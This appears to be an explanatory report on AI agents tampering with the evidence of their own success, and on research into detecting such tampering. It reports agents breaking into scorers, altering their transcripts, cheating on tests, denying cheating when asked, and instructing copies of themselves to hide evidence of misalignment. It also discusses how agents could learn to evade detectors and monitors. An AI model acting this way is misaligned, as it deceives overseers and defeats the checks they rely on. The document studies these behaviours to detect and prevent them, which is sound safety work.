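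The cheat let the agents produce the code that was supposed to prove success. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of their actions, to see whether they had obtained the code as intended. METR's full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the break-in seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. This resembles the integrity regress, because expecting a check on the evidence led the agents to look for ways to falsify what would be checked.

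METR examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in tampering with parts of them, although METR saw only small-scale tests of the technique. The agents were trying to defeat a scoring check that OpenAI had never switched on.

These percentages cover only agents that had joined an unsanctioned message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The counts may also be too low, since METR relied heavily on AI classifiers, which missed at least one agent that METR knew had altered its own transcript.

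### False reports to people

The tests and scorers above are programs, but a person may rely on what the model tells her, as the manager does when she asks the agent about its shift. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at what models said about their work in tests where they had to break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden string. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. Most of the common methods would leave the evidence intact.

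When AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of the denials may have been honest mistakes about the rules. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably claimed that its hacks were what users wanted. Its answers were informative at least for the chip task, where its plan was already in the conversation.

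More direct evidence of deceiving people comes from incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR during the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. In some of them, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR does not say how many times this happened, so the incidents do not show how common the behaviour was.

### What lowered the rates

Instructions meant to prevent cheating greatly reduced it in some settings and barely changed it in others. Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. On the conflicting versions of the shorter programming problems, it cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change cut GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. METR tried different wordings on one AI research task, with 20 runs of each. Telling o3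 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, had almost no effect. When o3 was told that it was helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, 14 of the 20 runs still included a plan to reward hack.

In another approach, Zhong and colleagues gave models an honest way to give up by letting them flag a faulty task for human attention, which ended the run. This cut the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Claude Opus 4.1. An agent that cared only about passing would not use the flag, because raising it means not passing. Many of the earlier passes are therefore hard to explain as simple pursuit of a score. The result suggests giving the tank-room agent credit for reporting that it can't establish whether there was a spill.

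Restricting access to the tests or scorer reduces tampering even if the model's inclinations stay the same. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the original, solvable tasks also fell. Read-only access restored that performance and prevented test edits from counting, but models could still write code for the specific test cases. When Atinafu and Cohen computed scores with untouched code stored outside the agents' workspace, no edit to the scorer succeeded, but the median running time rose by about 25% to 31%.

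Thaman cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) by making the environment harder to exploit, with no loss of success on the tasks. One change removed the folder where o3 had found a precomputed list of answers, and o3 then solved that task honestly. But models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

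### The evaluator deceived, and the motive

In all of these cases, the tampering could deceive a test, a scoring program or a person, but the agent itself usually had the evidence of its own tampering in view. The Hugging Face incident came closest to an agent fooling its later self. Some agents that had seen the shortcut answer tried to remove the evidence from their transcripts by triggering a reset, which would have erased recent entries and also returned the agent's own memory to an earlier state. An agent that managed this would have tampered with the evidence and then forgotten doing so. METR found no sign that any of them succeeded, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer.

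None of these experiments tested the epistemic fix by comparing a goal met when the agent has no record of an outcome with one that requires it to know the outcome didn't happen. They mostly asked models to produce something, such as working code or a stolen string. A language model also has no separate knowledge base in which a missing fact automatically counts as false. The experiments support the more general prediction that an agent able to alter the evidence of its success will sometimes do so, but they don't show an agent switching from unplugging a sensor to faking its readings because a designer changed the goal.

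These cases also don't settle why the models tampered. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. It suggests that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. If so, the rewards that matter are those from the training tasks, and the score on a given test may have little influence. The models' written reasoning helps explain the tampering only some of the time. Agents in the Hugging Face incident often wrote that they wanted to trick the scorer, but AISI found that models often cheated without any written reasoning about it.

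The rates also count only the tampering that researchers noticed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. Its 2025 post explains how training could cause this. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, they discourage hacking but also reward any hack that the monitor misses.

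## Detecting measurement tampering with learned models

An evaluator that reads only the log can't distinguish a shift that was really dry from a faked one, however its designer defines knowledge. A learned model could use evidence that the log leaves out. Suppose the plant also stores every motor command the agent sends to its arm and valves. The manager can't interpret the thousands of commands from each shift, but they include the ones that tied the string. A model trained to predict the float readings from the commands may have to learn, in some form, what those commands do to the ball.

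Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built datasets for testing this idea. Each example pairs a text, such as a program or a plan, with several yes-or-no measurements of a single outcome. Write $m_1, \ldots, m_k$ for the measurements and $y$ for the outcome, with 1 for yes. If every measurement is positive, there are two possibilities:

- real positive: all $m_i = 1$ and $y = 1$
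- fake positive: all $m_i = 1$ and $y = 0$

The detector has to tell these apart, and its designer has no true labels for the cases where tampering might have happened.

"All measurements positive" corresponds to recorded knowledge in the epistemic fix. In the tank room, it is a log full of "float down" entries, and a fake positive is the same log when the floor is wet. The detector therefore starts with a shift that has already passed the goal test.

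### A model that represents what the sensors miss

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem behind this work with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault from thieves. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good. Some footage looks good only because the actions tampered with the camera. The model presumably has to represent the tampering in its internal state to predict such footage accurately, even though the footage doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that uses this internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, and two different reporters fit those answers equally well. The "direct translator" reports what the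 model represents about the vault, while the "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and the training data has no examples of that.

### Four datasets

Each of Roger and colleagues' datasets has a trusted set and an untrusted set. The trusted examples are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the outcome. For the untrusted examples, the detector's designer has only the measurements. In the tank room, the trusted shifts might be the ones where the agent followed a short written procedure while the manager watched.

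The first dataset consists of short Python programs about a vault, a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. The program then prints the greatest shine and hardness of any item in the vault, along with the vault's contents. Each measurement checks whether one of these three outputs fits a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has overwritten the functions that report shine and contents. This dataset is the closest of the four to an avoidance goal, since the desired outcome is that nobody removes the diamond. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives.

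For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor in each story looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and follows up the transactions. GPT-4 also judged what each check would find and whether the money was really there. In one fake positive, the system builds a copy of the bank's website and sends the auditor a fraudulent email with the new address. Some other stories are meant to mislead a detector by having the system earn its profit through hacking or forgery, or by having outsiders try to make a successful system look like a failure.

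The third is very artificial. Each example has a passage of text and a list of instructions such as "if the text is technical, add a rant". The outcome is whether the passage meets the last condition on the list. If it does, three edits are made to the passage. The three measurements each check for one of these features in the edited passage: positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film. Other instructions can add similar features, so all three measurements can be positive even if the passage did not meet the last condition.

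In the fourth dataset, the outcome is whether a program is correct and the measurements are its test results. For example, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first one, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted examples are functions of at most four lines. The test results accurately reflect what the function returned, so this dataset concerns incomplete evidence more than tampering.

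### Training a detector without labelled fakes

Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict, from the text alone, each measurement and whether all of them will be positive. This training uses both sets and needs no true labels. The model converts each example into an embedding, a long list of numbers from which it makes its predictions. Most of the detectors are probes, simple classifiers that take the embedding as input and leave the model unchanged. The difficulty is choosing what to train the probe on.

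Two simple baselines do without a probe on the finished predictor. One trains a model only on the trusted set, in the hope that it learns to recognise the outcome and not just positive measurements. The other uses the predictor's own confidence, in the hope that it is less sure of readings that depend on tampering. The other methods are more elaborate:

- A trusted-set probe learns to predict the outcome from the predictor's embeddings of trusted examples.
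- Probing for evidence of tampering contrasts trusted examples with untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. If two floats read "down" and a third reads "up", the agent may have tied down two and missed the third. The hope is that failed tampering resembles successful tampering inside the model.
- Dirtiness probing contrasts trusted positives with untrusted positives, both real and fake. Either kind may look unfamiliar, but fakes may look more so.
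- Probing after concept erasure (PACE) removes the information that real and fake positives share, then trains a probe on the trusted set with what remains.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. For untrusted examples with all measurements positive, it trains the separate predictions but not the joint one. The joint prediction then can't learn from the fakes, and may come to depend on the outcome alone.

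The erasure step in PACE is a projection. Let $d$ be the difference between the average embedding of untrusted positives and that of untrusted negatives, and let $n = d/\lVert d \rVert$. Each embedding $z$ becomes

$$z' = z - (z \cdot n)\,n$$

A probe on $z'$ can no longer use the direction that separates positive from negative readings, so it has to rely on some other feature that predicts the outcome on trusted examples.

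Roger and colleagues score each detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. As an upper bound, they train the same models with the true labels, which a real designer would not have.

### The 2023 results

| Dataset | What worked best | What fell short |
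|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | probing for evidence of tampering (0.93) and dirtiness probing (0.91) | both simple baselines |
| Generated stories | probing for evidence of tampering, then dirtiness probing and PACE | exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines, some of which ranked fakes above real positives |
| Text properties | probing for evidence of tampering | every technique remained well below the ceiling |
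| Function correctness | the simple baselines | all the more elaborate techniques |

The two AUROCs in the table are for a model with 350 million parameters. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the techniques came to the ceiling. In their results, they state that no technique came close on the vault or the stories, but in their discussion, they describe the best techniques on those two datasets as almost matching it.

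The models predicted the measurements poorly on the last two datasets, which may explain part of the failure there. Their AUROC for predicting whether all measurements would be positive was 0.93 on the vault and 0.91 on the stories, but only 0.75 on text properties and 0.80 on function correctness. These scores don't measure how well a detector spotted fakes.

Another possible explanation is that failed tampering leaves no clear evidence in those two datasets. A wrong function can easily pass some tests and fail others without any tampering, so disagreement between the tests gives a probe little evidence of tampering. Disagreement is a much stronger sign of tampering in the vault dataset.

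Even the good results on the vault call for some caution. Performance held up on programs that used actions missing from the training data, but it also stayed much the same when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. They took this as a hint that the models mostly relied on patterns unrelated to understanding Python. Exclusion fine-tuning also probably succeeded for a different reason than its inventors had in mind. It scored 0.89, but a version without the part meant to exploit the model's internal structure scored 0.90.

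The most informative failure came from a variant of the stories in which the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Probing for evidence of tampering did poorly here, apparently because the probe learned to recognise "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "somebody tampered". Successful tampering leaves no evidence to find, so such a probe misses it. This is close to the human simulator, since the probe tracks what the overseer would notice. Retraining the whole model worked much better on this variant, with some versions reaching 0.90 to 0.95.

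These results come from 2023 models with at most 7 billion parameters, and they don't show how well the same techniques would work on much more capable models. A stronger predictor might represent either tampering or the overseer's beliefs more clearly.

### Flagging positives with an unusual cause

In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a more general method called mechanistic anomaly detection. The designer records what normally happens inside a model when it produces a positive result on trusted examples. The detector then flags any later positive result that comes from a different internal process. This doesn't require anyone to understand either process.

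Roger and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary robot that understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. The robot traces how the predictor arrived at the first measurement, then tries to guess the others. For a real positive, it finds the familiar step where the predictor computes that the diamond is there, so it expects the other measurements to be positive too. For a fake positive, it finds an unfamiliar route to the first measurement and has no basis for guessing the rest. This assumes that the predictor computes once whether the diamond is there and reuses the answer for every measurement, which might not be true.

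In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many practical anomaly detectors. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a "Bob-like" one. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions, then had to tell Alice questions from Bob questions on harder examples with unfamiliar names. The shortcut represents the unusual cause, although no sensor or record is false.

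One of their simpler detectors measures how far the model's internal activity $z$ is from its average on trusted examples, allowing for how much that activity normally varies:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the trusted activity. A large distance means that the model's activity is unusual, but the cause may be something other than tampering.

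No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detectors given unlabelled test examples as well as trusted ones had average AUROCs between about 0.78 and 0.94, and those given only trusted examples did modestly worse. Detection was generally harder on Llama, where average AUROCs on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the test that used a single Alice and a single Bob. This suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the names.

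The averages were similar whether or not the shortcut happened to give the correct answer, so these detectors respond to how the model reached its answer and not just to wrong answers. In the tank room, a similar detector would flag a tied-down float even when the floor is dry. Roger and colleagues left cases like this out of their vault evaluation, reasoning that detecting either the diamond or the tampering can remove the incentive to tamper. This is consistent with the payoffs used earlier, since careful work has a higher payoff than faking whether the detector flags every faked shift or only those with a wet floor.

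Roger and colleagues also suggest combining several detectors. This would help most if the detectors failed on different tasks, but Johnston and colleagues found that tasks hard for one detector were usually hard for the others.

### Training classifiers to disagree

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that more than one rule fits the trusted examples. Its method, ACE, trains several classifiers on the same labelled data. It then finds the unlabelled examples from the harder set on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. Ideally, one classifier ends up following the outcome and another follows the readings.

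Daniels and colleagues report that ACE is competitive on Roger and colleagues' benchmark without using any untrusted measurements, which matters if a designer suspects that the agent has corrupted them. But training the classifiers to disagree doesn't show which one to trust. Daniels and colleagues suggest choosing between them with a small number of true labels from the harder set, so the manager would have to find out what really happened in a few doubtful shifts.

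The designer must also set a minimum for how often the two rules disagree. In tests on six other datasets, ACE with a minimum of 50% did poorly when the actual rate of disagreement was lower. In a tank room where the agent rarely fakes the readings, the rules would rarely disagree, so the designer would need a low minimum.

In the 2025 results, detection falls short of what the epistemic fix needs. Detectors often beat chance by a wide margin, but a designer can't assume that one will work on a new task. Johnston and colleagues think current methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. Neither 2025 paper tested a detector against an agent trying to evade it.

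### Estimating whether the sensors worked

Sensor-relative belief gives the evaluator a conditional: if the sensors were working, there was no spill. Logic can't establish from the log that they were working in this particular shift, but a detector can estimate how likely it is. If the evaluator is certain of the conditional, then

$$P(no\ spill) \geq P(working)$$

so a well-founded estimate of 0.97 that the sensors were working makes it at least 97% likely that the floor was dry.

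An AUROC doesn't give this probability, which also depends on how common fakes are. For a rough estimate, suppose the detector's scores for real and fake positives follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.93. If the designer sets the threshold so that 10% of real positives fail, the detector catches about 79% of fakes. In the vault's untrusted training data, one positive in five is fake, so a positive that passes the detector would be real about 94% of the time, compared with 80% without the detector. If half of all positives were fake, a positive that passes would be real about 81% of the time.

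Setting the threshold is also difficult, because the designer has no labelled fakes to calibrate it with. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled positives on the vault and treated the lower curve as the scores of the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of fakes through, and their two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They warn that this may be harder on real data, where different kinds of tampering could produce several clusters of scores.

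A detector that is too weak to make the manager confident may still deter the agent. If the agent loses its reward whenever the detector flags a shift, the detector works like the inspector described earlier. With 10% false alarms, it must catch more than 14.5% of fakes to deter faking in the base case, and more than 46% on the harder job, where care succeeds 60% of the time. A detector that catches 79% is good enough for both, but falls just short of the 80% needed for the impossible job.

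The detector doesn't end the integrity regress, since the evaluator's confidence now depends on the detector being right. But the regress matters less here than it would if the evaluator relied on another float, because string in the drain doesn't change the record of the agent's commands.

### What the estimate takes for granted

All these methods assume the trusted examples are clean. If the manager wrongly marks a faked shift as trusted, the detector learns that commands for tying string are normal. Christiano and colleagues point out that training on mistaken labels also favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes while the direct translator contradicts them.

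The difference between real and fake positives must also carry over from easy cases to hard ones. On the generated stories, probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so the features they linked to success in the simple stories were more common among the fakes in the complicated ones. A designer without true labels would have no direct way to notice that the detector tended to rate fakes above real positives.

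Finally, the model has to represent the difference. A model could predict test results by checking only the lines of code that each test runs, without representing whether the function as a whole is correct. In the tank room, this requirement is easier to meet for detecting tampering than for detecting a spill. A model that predicts readings only by tracking the ball may represent nothing about the floor, but it still has to represent the string, because the string affects the ball. If the detector can establish that the ball was free, the "down" readings are enough to show that there was no spill.

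*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up post by members of Roger and colleagues' team, argues that tampering should be easier to detect than other things a model represents but its overseers can't see. Failed tampering may leave evidence, and fake readings agree with each other for a different reason than real ones do. The post concedes that these properties are fuzzy and that it has no precise definition for deciding whether a given dataset has them.

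Evidence of attempted tampering doesn't show who attempted it. If an intruder tries to tie down the float and the agent stops him, the commands and readings may resemble those from a shift when the agent tied it down itself. A detector that penalised both cases would discourage the agent from protecting its sensors.

### Training the agent against the detector

Roger and colleagues' datasets are fixed, so nothing in them adapts to avoid detection. They acknowledge this limitation and propose testing detectors against agents that have an incentive to evade them. The average detection rate is misleading when an agent can choose how to tamper. Suppose an agent has two ways to fake a dry floor, each of which loses it 2 points, and the detector catches 95% of one kind and 10% of the other. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the detector catches 52.5%, far above the 14.5% needed to deter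 tampering. But the agent will use only the second method, because it is worth 7 points, compared with 6.55 for careful work with 10% false alarms.

Training can produce the same result even if the agent doesn't plan it, because penalising the tampering a detector catches also rewards the tampering it misses, as METR pointed out about monitors. A commenter on the follow-up post argues that a capable enough agent will eventually evade detection rather than refrain from tampering.

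The reply in that discussion is that the detector should use the model's internal state as well as what the overseer can see. If getting a high rating by tampering is clearly different, inside the model, from getting one by doing the work, a fixed detector might keep recognising tampering as the agent improves. No experiment yet supports this hope. It is also less secure if the detector reads the same network that the designer is training, because training could change the internal state until the detector no longer fires. Using a separate predictor avoids this direct effect of training, but the agent may still find plans that the predictor misjudges.

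Another commenter doubts that there is always a clear line between tampering and acceptable behaviour. An agent that learns from users' ratings can shift gradually from pleasing users to manipulating them, and penalising obvious manipulation might leave an agent that manipulates them less obviously. Tying down a float is a more distinct act. If the detector caught an act like that, the first commenter would treat it as a sign that something had gone badly wrong and shut the system down, instead of adjusting the reward and carrying on. Used this way, the detector puts no pressure on the agent to evade it during training, as long as the designer doesn't keep restarting training until the detector finds nothing.

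An agent that learns to avoid visible inconsistency can also leave a detector with too little training data. Probing for evidence of tampering learns from examples where the measurements disagree, and such an agent will produce few of them. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the agent to tamper in a setting where it does little harm. These examples would have to resemble what the real agent does, which again raises the question of whether the difference the detector learns carries over to the real agent's tampering.

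Asking the model whether it tampered might be simpler. Roger and colleagues expect this to work on at least some of their datasets, and GPT-4's answers supplied the true labels for the stories. In the follow-up discussion, one participant considers it plausible that asking will be enough even for quite powerful models. But Roger and colleagues expect it to be unreliable when the model can infer more from the record than people can, because its answer may then reflect what people would believe. AISI also found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating, which is another reason not to rely on the answer alone.
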